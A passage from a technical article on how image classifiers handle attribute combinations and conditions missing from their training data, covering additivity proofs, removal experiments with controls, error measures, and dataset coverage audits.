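|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Linear classifier recovers the attributes with less than 80% accuracy | About chance |
| About 25% to 75% | Linear classifier recovers the attributes, but their vectors only begin to add up | 60% to 80% |
| Above about 75% | Vectors nearly add up (R² above 0.8) and are almost perpendicular | Above 90% on most datasets |

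In the middle phase, the network's features contain the information needed to recognise a red 7, but its last layer hasn't learned to use it correctly for that combination. A few labelled red 7s might therefore be enough to fix the last layer. In the earliest phase, the features themselves are poor.

### When two combinations per value are enough

Additive features make it possible to work out an unseen combination from seen ones. Suppose that the features of a red 7 are h(red 7) = u(red) + v(7), the sum of a vector for the colour and a vector for the digit, and that the same holds for every other combination. Then

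h(red 7) = h(red 1) − h(green 1) + h(green 7)

because u(green) and v(1) cancel. Longer chains of additions and subtractions reach the unseen cells of larger grids. In the three-colour example, h(red 6) = h(red 3) − h(green 3) + h(green 6), and the training data contains all three combinations on the right.

Uselis and colleagues prove that with such features, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that is right on every unseen combination, however large n is. With ten colours and ten digits, 20 of the 100 combinations would do. The proof makes three assumptions:

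- The features are exactly additive.
- The 2n attribute vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that colour and digit don't share directions.
- Every training combination has the same number of images, and other attributes, such as position, vary evenly within each combination.

The proof treats the 2n training combinations as 2n independent equations, but one is redundant, because adding the same vector to every colour and subtracting it from every digit leaves all the sums unchanged. The conclusion still holds because the proof also requires the vectors for each attribute to average to zero, which rules out such a shift.

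The choice of combinations matters too. If red and green appear only with 0 and 3, and blue and yellow only with 6 and 9, every value appears in two combinations. But no chain of seen cells leads to red 6, so the argument fails. The grid experiments avoid this by linking all the values in a single loop.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue the converse. They consider models that read each attribute from the features with a linear classifier. Such a model must have additive features, with perpendicular directions for different attributes, if it is to be right on all combinations and give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset it trained on. They prove this for attributes with two values. The three-cell table above is one permitted subset, where green 1s are the starting point,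 red 1s differ from them only in colour, and green 7s differ from them only in shape.

Networks that start from random weights don't have such features, so they need more than two combinations per value. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They asked the models to draw shapes in colours those shapes had never had in training. With about 15,000 training images each time, accuracy was near 40% when each shape had appeared in an average of two colours, between 59% and 100% for four colours, and 100% for six or more. When they held the total number of images fixed, adding combinations improved accuracy, even though each combination then had fewer images.

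The models stayed inaccurate on one pair of attributes, shape and number. Even with 75% of the combinations in training, they drew the right shape in only 10.0% of unseen cases and the right number in 46.4%. Objects touched in most of these pictures, and the scoring program treated touching objects as one, so the scores may understate what the models had learned about shape.

With three or more attributes, careful selection can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes a robot arm that puts one of three objects into one of three containers and moves it to one of three stations. The researchers trained it on nine of the 27 tasks, using an orthogonal set in which each object goes once with each container and once with each station. The robot succeeded about as often on the 18 unseen tasks as on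 the nine it had practised, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Which wrong answer to expect

A model that uses colour as a shortcut should wrongly give the label that went with the misleading colour in training. When an attribute's values shade into each other, the model can also give a neighbouring value. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, trained diffusion models on ten-by-ten grids of combinations with between one and eight diagonals removed. They kept the total number of images about the same by drawing more from the remaining combinations. Accuracy on the unseen combinations fell as they removed more diagonals. Larger datasets raised this accuracy, unlike in the classifier experiments, but it still declined with each increase in the number of missing diagonals.

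With half the combinations missing, the wrong colours were usually similar to the right ones. Purple, for example, shifted towards red and blue. Wrong counts were typically off by one. When the models had to place one sphere at a given angle from another, the errors had no clear pattern. When the researchers asked for two kinds of object that had never appeared together, the models often drew only one of them.

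We can't assume that classifiers make the same confusions as diffusion models, because they label pictures rather than generate them. But the results suggest that it's reasonable to start by predicting near misses for colour and number, and scattered errors for spatial relations.

A gap in one attribute can also cause errors in others. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on size, position, shape and colour together, then asked for positions outside the training range. Accuracy on shape fell from 100% to 32.0%, although the training data included every requested shape, while accuracy on colour stayed at 100%. Asking for unfamiliar sizes did not affect position, shape or colour. A developer who checks only the attribute with the gap could miss errors in the others.

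### Distance from the training data, and networks that separate attributes

Some missing combinations have closer neighbours in the training data than others. A small blue cube is a fairly easy test if the training data has small orange cubes, and a harder one if no training picture shares more than one of its attributes. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, varied this closeness in more than 5,000 training runs on six datasets. Models generally did better when test pictures shared more attributes with their closest training picture. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most were almost perfect as long as a test picture shared at least two attributes with some training picture, and struggled when it might share only one. No model could properly handle attribute values it had never seen. Training for up to 240 times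 as many steps didn't change the overall pattern.

They also tried a separate network for each attribute, so that training on colour labels couldn't alter the features used for shape. This improved accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points over the best ordinary design, but made the model several times larger. A smaller version separates only the first layer, which makes the model 6.4% to 16% larger. On CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes, this version got every attribute right for 54.3% of unseen combinations, compared with 24.7% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

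These designs need a label for every attribute, and they can't resolve the ambiguity in the two-by-two table with two empty cells. If every 1 is red and every 7 is green, a separate shape network can still use colour to tell the digits apart.

Another approach is to use object-centric models, which summarise a picture as a short list of objects, whereas most vision models describe it as a grid of patches. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) left half the colours of one shape out of the training data and asked models to reproduce pictures of the missing combinations. An object-centric model had an error of 9.76 and an ordinary one 180.34, on a scale where errors below 20 are usually invisible. Each test used a single training run. In a follow-up, a classifier trained on an object-centric model's features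 still failed on unseen combinations of shape and rotation, so a model that can reproduce a missing combination may not be able to classify it.

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested recognition more directly, with questions about rendered scenes. They started from DINOv2, a large vision model that its developers trained on images without labels, and built an object-centric version of it. A second, smaller model used the features to answer the questions. On one dataset, CLEVRTex, the accuracy for scenes with unseen objects was as follows:

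| Object combinations in training | Patches, small answering model | Objects, small answering model | Patches, larger answering model | Objects, larger answering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| About half as many | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| About a quarter as many | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Separating objects helps most when the answering model is small, and hardly at all when the model is larger and combinations are scarce. Kapl and colleagues also gave the answering model a list of each object's true attributes instead of image features. Its accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped notably as they removed training combinations, so even perfect features don't prevent the later layers from learning a shortcut.

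Changing the architecture has helped less on more abstract tasks. In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) trained several architectures to transform objects on a grid, for example by moving or rotating them. Two were chosen for their supposed ability to combine steps, but all of them consistently failed on new combinations of familiar elements.

### Whether large-scale pretraining fills the gaps

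Many developers start with a model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images. That collection may have included red 7s, or the model may at least have learned to treat colour and shape separately. But when Uselis and colleagues tabulated which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, they found that most combinations never do. "Melted apple" and "tiny seat" are among those that appear rarely or not at all.

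They then tested the features of pretrained models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They left each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its features for some combinations. The best results on FSprites came from classifiers with two hidden layers:

| Combinations used to train the classifier | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64% | 70% |
| 50% | 74% | 83% |
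| 75% | 79% | 91% |
| 93% | 84% | 95% |

Pretrained models did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they still needed many combinations. The researchers also applied the method from their proof, using only two combinations per value. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one attribute, but no model was perfect. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. These results suggest that the features are partly additive, and the same researchers' 2026 paper reports that models with more additive features do better on unseen combinations.

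Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretraining had the opposite effect, with networks pretrained on ImageNet generally doing worse than networks trained from scratch. They continued training the whole network on the new task, whereas Uselis and colleagues froze the features. Further training might have overwritten useful features, but the studies also used different datasets and chose the missing combinations differently, so the cause is unclear.

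Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that pretraining fills gaps, in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They searched the pretraining data of several CLIP models for 945 kinds of object, then selected ordinary test photographs whose objects had each appeared in that data, but never all together. Given a caption, the models ranked the right photograph in their top ten about as often for these new combinations as for known ones. They did slightly worse at finding the right caption for a photograph.

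Performance on new combinations depended on how common the individual objects were. Wiedemer and colleagues predicted it from the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. If one object has a million pretraining images and another has 100, the mean is 10,000, so the rare object lowers the predicted performance on the pair. By this account, a developer worried about an unusual pair of objects should first collect more examples of the rarer one.

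This result is impressive because the photographs are real and the researchers checked the pretraining data. But a cat beside a toaster is probably an easier combination than a white dog. The model can recognise the cat and the toaster separately because they occupy different parts of the picture, whereas a white coat and a dog's shape share the same pixels and can suggest different labels. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their result to extend to attributes such as colour, but they didn't test that. Their count could also have missed some pairs, because it included an object only if the caption mentioned it and a tagging program found it in the image.

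Even this check is impossible for models with undisclosed training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that a high score may then mean only that the model had already seen the test combinations. It also argues that many positive results elsewhere may come from benchmark design.

Pretraining seems to reduce errors on missing combinations but not eliminate them, and it helps more with pairs of separate objects than with attributes of a single object. A developer who relies on a pretrained model should still test it on the combinations missing from their own data.

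### Night, weather and other missing conditions

We can treat a missing condition as a missing combination of object and setting, or an empty cell in a table with objects as rows and settings as columns. If the training data has night photographs of cars but none of pedestrians, the cell for pedestrians at night is empty. With no night photographs at all, the whole night column is empty, and the additive argument doesn't apply because no training picture contains the vector for night.

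Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ran a controlled experiment of this kind, with drawing style as the setting. They trained CLIP models from scratch on photographs of every class and varied which sketches and other kinds of drawing they added. They kept the total number of images similar. The test used sketches of a fixed group of classes, and the models had to choose from a longer list of labels:

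| Sketches in training | Other drawing styles in training | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 19.5% |
| None | Yes | 30.1% |
| Other classes on the list of labels | No | 19.2% |
| Other classes on the list of labels | Yes | 28.1% |
| Only classes not on the list | No | 27.1% |
| Only classes not on the list | Yes | 36.9% |
| Tested classes included | Yes | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings and other drawings to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the data contained no sketches. Adding sketches of some classes then lowered it slightly, to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that, because only some labels came with sketches, the model learned the shortcut that a sketch must belong to one of those labels, which is wrong for every test picture. When they replaced these sketches with sketches of classes that weren't on the list,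 accuracy rose to 36.9%. That supports their explanation, though accuracy was still below the 44.3%.

The effect was much stronger for quickdraw, a collection of very simple line drawings. A model trained on quickdraw drawings of some classes recognised 50.7% of new drawings of those classes, but only 1.7% of drawings of the other classes, even though its training data included photographs and other pictures of them. The researchers traced the failure to the middle of the network, which processed quickdraw drawings with more separate features and neurons than it used for other styles.

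If night behaves like a drawing style, then collecting night photographs only of cars could make the model worse at recognising pedestrians at night, because it could learn that dark scenes contain cars. Training on a variety of other conditions, such as dusk, fog and rain, might help even without any night photographs. Kempf and colleagues tested only drawing styles, so both predictions need a direct test.

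A missing condition probably causes more errors if it alters the object than if it alters only the surroundings. Kapl and colleagues repeated one of their tests with unseen backgrounds and got very similar accuracy, which suggests that the unfamiliar objects were the main difficulty. A new viewpoint, however, changes the object's outline. When Montero and colleagues left out half the rotations of a heart, even their object-centric model drew the missing ones badly. They suspected that this was because no shape in the training data had a notch like the one at the top of the heart at those angles.

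To check this, they built a dataset of pieces made from five squares, all with straight lines and right angles. They left out half the rotations of four pieces, but the other eight still showed lines and corners at those angles. This time an object-centric model reproduced the missing rotations well, with an error of 2.15, against 10.55 for an ordinary model. So when an object is missing a viewpoint, it may help to include photos of other objects with similar parts from that angle.

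## Running a removal experiment

A developer who suspects a gap usually can't measure its effect, because the inputs missing from the training data are missing from the test data too. In a removal experiment, the developer creates a gap on purpose. They pick a kind of input that the data does contain, retrain the model without it and record what changes. The result can also help predict the effect of a similar gap that nobody can fill yet.

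### The training sets and their controls

Suppose the training data has 60,000 handwritten digits, 6,000 of each, and the developer wants to know what a gap at 7 would do. The procedure is:

1. Write down a rule that defines the group, and find every member of it in the data.
2. Build three training sets: all 60,000 pictures, the 54,000 that are not 7s, and 54,000 left after deleting 6,000 pictures at random.
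3. For the models that train without 7s, also remove the 7s from the validation data, the examples used to choose settings and decide when to stop training.
4. Train several models on each set, changing only the random seed, and draw a new random deletion for each seed.
5. Test every model on the same pictures, including 7s, and report the results for 7s separately.

The models trained on the full data show how hard the group is when nothing is missing. The models trained after random deletion show how much the error rate rises from having less data. Suppose the error rate on white dogs is 8% with the full data, 10% after random deletion and 41% with white dogs removed. The smaller dataset then accounts for 2 points of the increase and the gap for the other 31.

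*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) uses a version of this control. It compares removing the training images most similar to a test set with removing the least similar images or random ones. Removing the most similar images hurt performance more.

Removing a subgroup requires one more control, because it also changes the balance between classes. If 400 of 1,000 dogs are white and there are also 1,000 cats, removing the white dogs leaves 600 dogs against 1,000 cats. The model may then favour "cat" because cats are more common. Deleting 400 random dogs instead creates the same imbalance, so any remaining difference between the two models is due to coat colour. Deleting 400 random pictures from the whole set wouldn't work as this control, because it leaves about 800 of each animal.

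The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary between runs. If the error rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs, its average has a standard error of 1.7 points over three runs and 0.9 points over ten. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used three retrained networks for most of their tests, which was enough because their results hardly varied.

### Making sure the group is really gone

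Removing a group from a large collection is harder when the group has no label of its own, because someone has to find its members first. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether CLIP recognises drawings because it generalises from photographs or because its training data contains drawings. The researchers started with the roughly 200 million images left after removing near-duplicates from LAION-400M. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural images, renditions (sketches, paintings and other drawings) or ambiguous, and used most of the labelled images to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the collection.

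They made the classifiers strict, so that 98% of the images accepted as natural in a validation sample were natural. As a result, the natural-image classifier found only 41% of the natural images in that sample. The final collection had 57 million images. Precision on a second sample was 95%, so the two estimates imply that between one and three million images in the collection may not be clean natural images. CLIP models trained on it did noticeably worse on renditions than models trained on the mixed data, which suggests that much of CLIP's skill with drawings came from seeing drawings in training.

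The researchers also checked a dataset from the earlier CLIP study, with the images most similar to several test sets already removed. At least 6.4% of its 187 million images, or about 12 million, were still renditions. Removing near-copies of the test images therefore doesn't remove the whole group. The test sets needed cleaning too, since in several of them at least 5% of the images were of the wrong kind.

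A group can also survive inside a component that someone trained earlier. The Domain Transfer Network, a 2016 system that redraws pictures from one collection in the style of another, gives a clear example. It turned photographs of house numbers into handwritten digits, using features from a network already trained on house numbers. Its developers left the 3s out of different parts of the training data, then gave the system house-number 3s to redraw. A separate digit classifier, 99.4% accurate on real handwriting, read the results:

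| Where the developers left out the 3s | Redrawn 3s that the classifier read as "3" |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.67% |
| House numbers only | 93.33% |
| Handwritten digits only | 40.13% |
| House numbers and handwritten digits | 60.02% |
| Both, and the feature network's training data | 4.52% |

With no 3s in either collection, the system still drew a readable 3 in 60% of cases. But the feature network had been trained on 3s, and without that source of information the rate fell to 4.52%. The 60% result alone could therefore mislead a developer into thinking the system could invent a digit it had never seen. Hinton's student network, which recognised 3s after training without them, also got information about 3s from its teacher.

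Leaving out only the handwritten 3s did more harm than leaving out both handwritten and house-number 3s. According to the developers, this happened because the system still practised on house-number 3s but had no handwritten 3s to imitate, so it learned to turn the house-number 3s into other digits. They give only one figure for each condition, so the small difference between 94.67% and 93.33% may be due to chance.

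### Keeping or deleting the unused output

When the removed group is a whole class, developers must decide whether the retrained model keeps an output for it. The choice should match the situation the experiment is meant to forecast. If developers build the list of labels from the data, the model should have no output for the class, but if they fix the list in advance, it should keep the output even though no training example uses it.

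Keeping or removing an unused output barely affects which wrong label the model gives, as in the earlier example with labels A, B and C. But an unused output receives some of the probability, so confidence figures are comparable only between models with the same outputs.

Measures that depend on the number of labels need a similar adjustment. *OSR* (2026), which compares ways of removing labels from a trained classifier, divides one of its scores by the number of labels each model can still give. That number is ten for a CIFAR-10 model that keeps the removed label and smaller for a retrained model.

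### Measuring the errors

The first two figures to report are the error rate on the removed group and the error rate on everything else. If that group is an entire class, its error rate will be at or close to 100%, so measures that describe the wrong answers are more informative.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model trained without 7s labels 62% of the test 7s as "1", 21% as "9", 10% as "4" and 7% as "2". Entropy summarises how widely the wrong labels spread. If a fraction p(k) of the wrong answers has label k, the entropy in bits is

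H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

The terms for the four shares are 0.43, 0.47, 0.33 and 0.27, which add up to an entropy of 1.50 bits. An even spread over all nine wrong labels would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, and a single wrong label would give zero. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy converts it to an equivalent number of equally common labels. Here 2^1.50 is about 2.8, so the errors are as concentrated as an even split between roughly three labels.

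Entropy can mislead when the group is small. Four pictures can receive at most four different labels, so their entropy can't exceed 2 bits however erratic the model is. The result also depends on whether the developer calculates entropy for each run or for all runs together. If each of five models gives every 7 the same label, but no two models give the same one, the entropy is zero within each run and 2.32 bits for the pooled answers. Each model's errors then all fall on one label, but which label depends on the seed.

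**Do two runs agree on the same picture?** If the two models in the invented example had the same shares but assigned them to pictures independently, they would still agree on 44% of the 7s:

0.62² + 0.21² + 0.10² + 0.07² = 0.44

Agreement of 45% would therefore mean that the runs share little beyond an overall tendency to predict "1". Agreement of 85% would mean that they also tend to give the same picture the same label, perhaps because some people write 7s that look more like 9s.

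The developer should report the average confidence of the wrong answers and the share of them above a threshold such as 90%, and compare that share with the same share for correct answers on the other classes. An average of 75% could mean that every wrong answer has 75% confidence, or that half have 99% and half have 51%, and the 99% errors are much harder to catch. *Source-Free Class Relearning* reports that models gave substantially lower confidence to pictures of a removed class than to correctly classified pictures of the remaining classes. However, those models had unlearned the class after training on it, and a model that never saw the class could be more confident.

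Removing a class usually changes the average accuracy on the other classes little. In retraining experiments by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, removing one class moved ResNet18's accuracy on the rest from 94.74% to 94.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.52% to 78.30% on CIFAR-100. VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.68% to 93.45%. Some improvement is expected because a network without the label "automobile" can't mistake a truck for an automobile. The developer can remove this advantage by restricting the full model to the remaining labels too.

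The damage to similar classes is easier to see in the reliability of their labels than in the accuracy on each class. Suppose the test set has 1,000 pictures of each digit, and the model trained without 7s labels 990 of the 1s correctly but also labels 620 of the 7s as "1". Even if it labels no other digit "1", only 990 of the 1,610 pictures with that label are 1s, or about 61%, while accuracy on 1s is still 99%.

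*Label-Agnostic Forgetting* (2024) illustrates this inside a network trained on clothing. After the network was retrained without T-shirts, its features for T-shirt pictures moved closer to those for shirts and overlapped with them more. A developer looking for damage should therefore start with the classes most like the missing one.

### Removing classes from pretraining data

When a developer builds on a pretrained model, the gap may be in the pretraining data. Transfer learning means reusing a network trained on one dataset, the source, for a different task. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how each ImageNet class affects later tasks.

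Their method differs from removing one class at a time. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so a model that loses one breed can learn much the same features from the others. Jain and colleagues instead trained 7,540 models, each with a random collection of classes removed, and adapted them to the later task. They define the influence of a source class C on a test picture t as

influence = (average probability of the correct label for t when C was included) − (the same average when C was left out)

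Suppose that a model gives the correct label a probability of 80% if it was trained on at least one of two similar breeds, and 60% if it was trained on neither. Removing either breed alone changes nothing, but removing breeds at random reveals their influence. If each breed is independently included in the training data of a random half of the models, the average probability is 80% when the first breed is present. When it is absent, the second is also absent half the time, so the average falls to 70%. The influence of the first breed is therefore 10 points.

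The method still has trouble with very redundant groups. If any one of 100 dog breeds were enough, a random half of the classes would almost always include one, so every breed would seem to have no influence. A developer who wants to know what dogs contribute should remove all the dog breeds at once.

Jain and colleagues checked their estimates by removing the most influential classes and retraining. With CIFAR-10 as the later task, removing the most helpful classes reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of random classes. The helpful classes were often closely related to CIFAR-10 classes, as tailed frogs are to "frog" and sorrel horses are to "horse".

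Removing the most harmful classes from the pretraining data raised accuracy from 81.16% to 83.64% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.41% to 87.59% on a dataset of pets, but made no difference on a dataset of flowers. These are the best results from trying different numbers of removed classes, so they may slightly overstate the benefit. Choosing classes by hand was less reliable. Pretraining only on classes that people judged relevant gave 87.16% on pets but 75.53% on CIFAR-10, well below the 81.16% from the full dataset.

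Researchers can also use the influences to trace a particular mistake to a source class. The adapted models often labelled one CIFAR-10 picture of a dog as a horse, and the sorrel horse class had the most harmful influence on their predictions for that picture. Across 20 runs without that class, the models chose "dog" more often. Removal experiments can therefore trace errors to data that is present as well as to data that is missing.

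### Leaving out one malware group at a time

The same procedure works outside vision. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) studies classifiers that attribute malware to the hacking group behind it. Security analysts regularly encounter malware from groups that no training set contains.

The study used about 3,600 samples from 12 groups. Each of its 12 experiments removed one group from the training data but kept that group's samples in the test set, so a closed-set classifier had to attribute all of them to the wrong group. Precision is the share of attributions to a group that are correct. Averaged over the groups in proportion to their size, it fell from 91% with every group present to an average of 78% with one removed. The classifier still correctly identified about 90% of the samples from the remaining groups, so the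 damage was again to the reliability of the labels it assigned.

Precision fell to 89% without the smallest group, APT19, and to 54% without the largest, Gorgon Group. Much of this difference reflects how many samples each group has. Without Gorgon Group, the classifier attributed many of that group's 193 test samples to APT28 or APT29. Analysts suspect that Gorgon Group is based in Pakistan and the other two in Russia, so an investigator who trusted the classifier could blame the wrong country.

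Williams and colleagues then built a system that can abstain. It has a separate yes-or-no classifier for each group and tries them in order, starting with the most reliable. If none accepts a sample, the system gives no answer. For the removal experiments, the researchers deleted the missing group's classifier and retrained all the others, because those had trained on that group's samples as examples of "no".

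One version of the system abstained on an average of 45% of samples from the missing group, and a stricter version on 88%. The stricter version also answered less often for known groups, covering 78% of their samples instead of 93%. When Equation Group was the missing group, the abstention rate was 0% in the first version and 99% in the second, so tuning can affect whether a gap causes many confident errors or almost none. But even the stricter version abstained on only 53% of samples from Gorgon Group, and it attributed many of the others to APT28.

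In a larger test, Williams and colleagues trained the stricter version on 12 groups and tested it on samples from 72. It abstained on 94% of the samples from the 60 excluded groups and classified 70% of those from known groups. They report 92% precision and 95% accuracy on the samples it classified.

A low error rate on gap inputs can still produce many errors when most inputs come from the gap. The test set had 5,615 samples from excluded groups and 904 from known ones. If the system accepted 6% of the first and 70% of the second, it made about 340 attributions for samples from excluded groups and 630 for samples from known ones. Roughly a third of its attributions would then be wrong because the true group was not on the list. The reported 95% seems to fit these counts only if correct abstentions also count as correct answers.

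### Whether the errors are predictable

A removal experiment can show that a failure recurs, but D'Amour and colleagues give reasons to be careful about calling it predictable. They study underspecification, which occurs when a training procedure could return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Chance or a minor design choice then determines which model the developer gets. If the models also differ in how they treat a gap, the developer can't tell from the ordinary test score which kind they have.

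They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both fit the early cases equally well, but at the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and less than 5% in the second.

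Image classifiers can behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease caused by diabetes from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights of the final training stage. The models performed similarly on the standard test set, but varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Some extra variation was expected because there were only 287 of these photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated a 0.7% probability that sampling noise alone would produce such a difference. For two of the models, confidence was related to accuracy in nearly the same way on the four camera types in the training data, but in clearly different ways on the missing type.

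Large-scale pretraining reduces such disagreement but doesn't remove it. Two ResNet-50 networks trained with different seeds typically disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and about half of the ObjectNet pictures. For larger networks pretrained on 300 million images, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%. A developer also can't pick the right model by its accuracy on ordinary pictures, because among the 50 ResNet-50 networks this was a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted ones.

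When a group is small, differences between seeds need to be checked against chance. In a test of ten models that classify skin conditions, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the pictures and measured how much the models' accuracy varied on the random groups. For one skin type with 798 pictures, only 3% of the shuffles varied as much as the real group. For another with 437 pictures, 29% did, so chance could easily explain the difference. The same test can be used for a removed group.

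When models trained with several different seeds make the same error, we learn that this training procedure reliably produces it on this dataset. For example, the networks trained without automobiles consistently confused them with trucks. A different architecture or slightly different training data might not produce the same error. D'Amour and colleagues call their sets of retrained models a conservative indicator, because changing the seed produces only some of the models that fit the data equally well.

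Models can also agree because they share a starting point. The researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times and adapted each version to new tasks 20 times. They measured how closely the adapted models' associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics. On one task, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and depended partly on which of the five versions a model came from. A developer who adapts a single pretrained model with many random seeds would miss that part of the variation.

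Agreement between runs shows that an error is repeatable, but not that it was predictable. To test a forecast, the developer should write down the expected wrong labels and their shares before retraining, then compare them with the results. If the forecast for the missing 7s was 60% "1" and 20% "9", the invented result of 62% and 21% would support it. A result of 62% "4" would count against it, even if every seed produced it.

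## Auditing a dataset for gaps before training

A removal experiment measures the effect of a gap the developer already suspects. To find other gaps, the developer can audit the dataset by counting its examples of each kind of input the classifier will receive in use. An audit doesn't need a trained classifier, so the developer can do it while it is still easy to collect more pictures.

### Attributes and minimum counts

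The first step is to list the attributes that will matter when the model is used, whether or not the dataset records them. For a car's camera system, these might be time of day, weather, type of road and type of object. If an attribute has many possible values, as temperature does, the developer should divide it into a few ranges, or almost every value will look rare.

The list should also include the label that the classifier has to predict, or the audit will miss gaps such as white dogs.

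If the dataset doesn't record an attribute, people have to label it by hand or infer it. The date, time and place of a photograph are often enough to work out whether it was dark and what the weather was like.

The developer then sets a minimum number of examples per group and treats any group with fewer as a gap. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) suggests a minimum of about 30, and cites advice from survey research to have 20 to 50 people in each minor subgroup. Those numbers are meant for estimating averages, and a neural network may need many more examples to learn what a group looks like. Thirty video frames of one pedestrian are also much less useful than photographs of thirty different pedestrians.

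The test set needs its own minimum number of pictures for each group. If the true error rate on a group is 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 7 percentage points with 30 test pictures from that group and 2 points with 400.

### Counting combinations

Suppose the developer lists four attributes:

- time: day or night
- weather: clear, rain, fog or snow
- road: city street, country road or motorway
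- object: car, truck, cyclist or pedestrian

There are 2 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 96 full combinations. There are also 62 pairs of values from two different attributes, such as "night, pedestrian" or "snow, motorway":

(2 × 4) + (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) + (4 × 3) + (4 × 4) + (3 × 4) = 62

Now suppose that the dataset has no pedestrians at night but enough examples of everything else. The size of the gap depends on what we count:

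| What we count | Possible | Empty | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| Pairs | 62 | 1 | 98.4% |
| Triples | 128 | 7 | 94.5% |
| Full combinations | 96 | 12 | 87.5% |

The dataset has night pictures and pictures of pedestrians, but no pictures of pedestrians at night. A developer can find this gap by counting pairs of attributes, but not by checking one attribute at a time. Counting full combinations splits it into 12 gaps, one for each kind of weather on each kind of road, and hides their common cause.

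Covering every pair also takes far fewer pictures. Each picture contains six pairs, and 16 well-chosen full combinations include all 62. With 30 pictures of each combination, 480 pictures would cover every pair, while covering every full combination takes at least 2,880. But a dataset that covers every pair can still lack a triple. It might have pedestrians at night, pedestrians in fog, and foggy nights, but no pedestrians on a foggy night.

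The last column of the table is a measure from software testing known as t-way combinatorial coverage, where t is the number of attributes in each combination. If Uᵗ is the set of all valid combinations of t values and Dᵗ is the set of those that appear in dataset D, then

t-way coverage = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

To compute it for pairs, a program reads through the pictures, ticks off the six pairs in each and divides the number ticked by 62. Software testers count small combinations because most software faults involve only two, three or four interacting components. Accidents can also involve several conditions at once. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck.

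A list of all possible combinations may include many that never occur. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore introduced a measure that compares two datasets. If S is the training data and T is a sample from use, it is the share of combinations in T that are missing from S:

set difference = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

If a trial drive recorded all 62 pairs, including pedestrians at night, the set difference for the example would be 1/62, or 1.6%. It would still be 1.6% even if pedestrians at night appeared in a tenth of the trial pictures, because the measure counts each combination once. The developer should therefore also report the share of pictures taken in use that contain at least one missing combination.

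### Maximal uncovered patterns

Asudeh and colleagues developed a way to describe gaps in as few lines as possible. A pattern fixes some attributes and leaves the others open, which they mark with an X. If the attributes are time, weather, road and object, in that order, the pattern for pedestrians at night is (night, X, X, pedestrian). A pattern is uncovered if fewer examples match it than the minimum count. An uncovered pattern is maximal if it becomes covered whichever fixed value is replaced with an X.

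Each attribute can take any of its values or an X, so the example has 3 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 300 patterns. The missing pedestrians leave 20 of them uncovered: one pair, seven triples and 12 full combinations. Only (night, X, X, pedestrian) is maximal, since (night, X, X, X) and (X, X, X, pedestrian) have enough examples. The other 19 are special cases of it, so an audit report can describe the whole gap in one line.

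With more attributes, checking every pattern takes too long. Thirteen yes-or-no attributes already give about 1.6 million patterns. Asudeh and colleagues offer three faster methods, which all rely on the fact that a pattern can't have more matches than a more general version of it:

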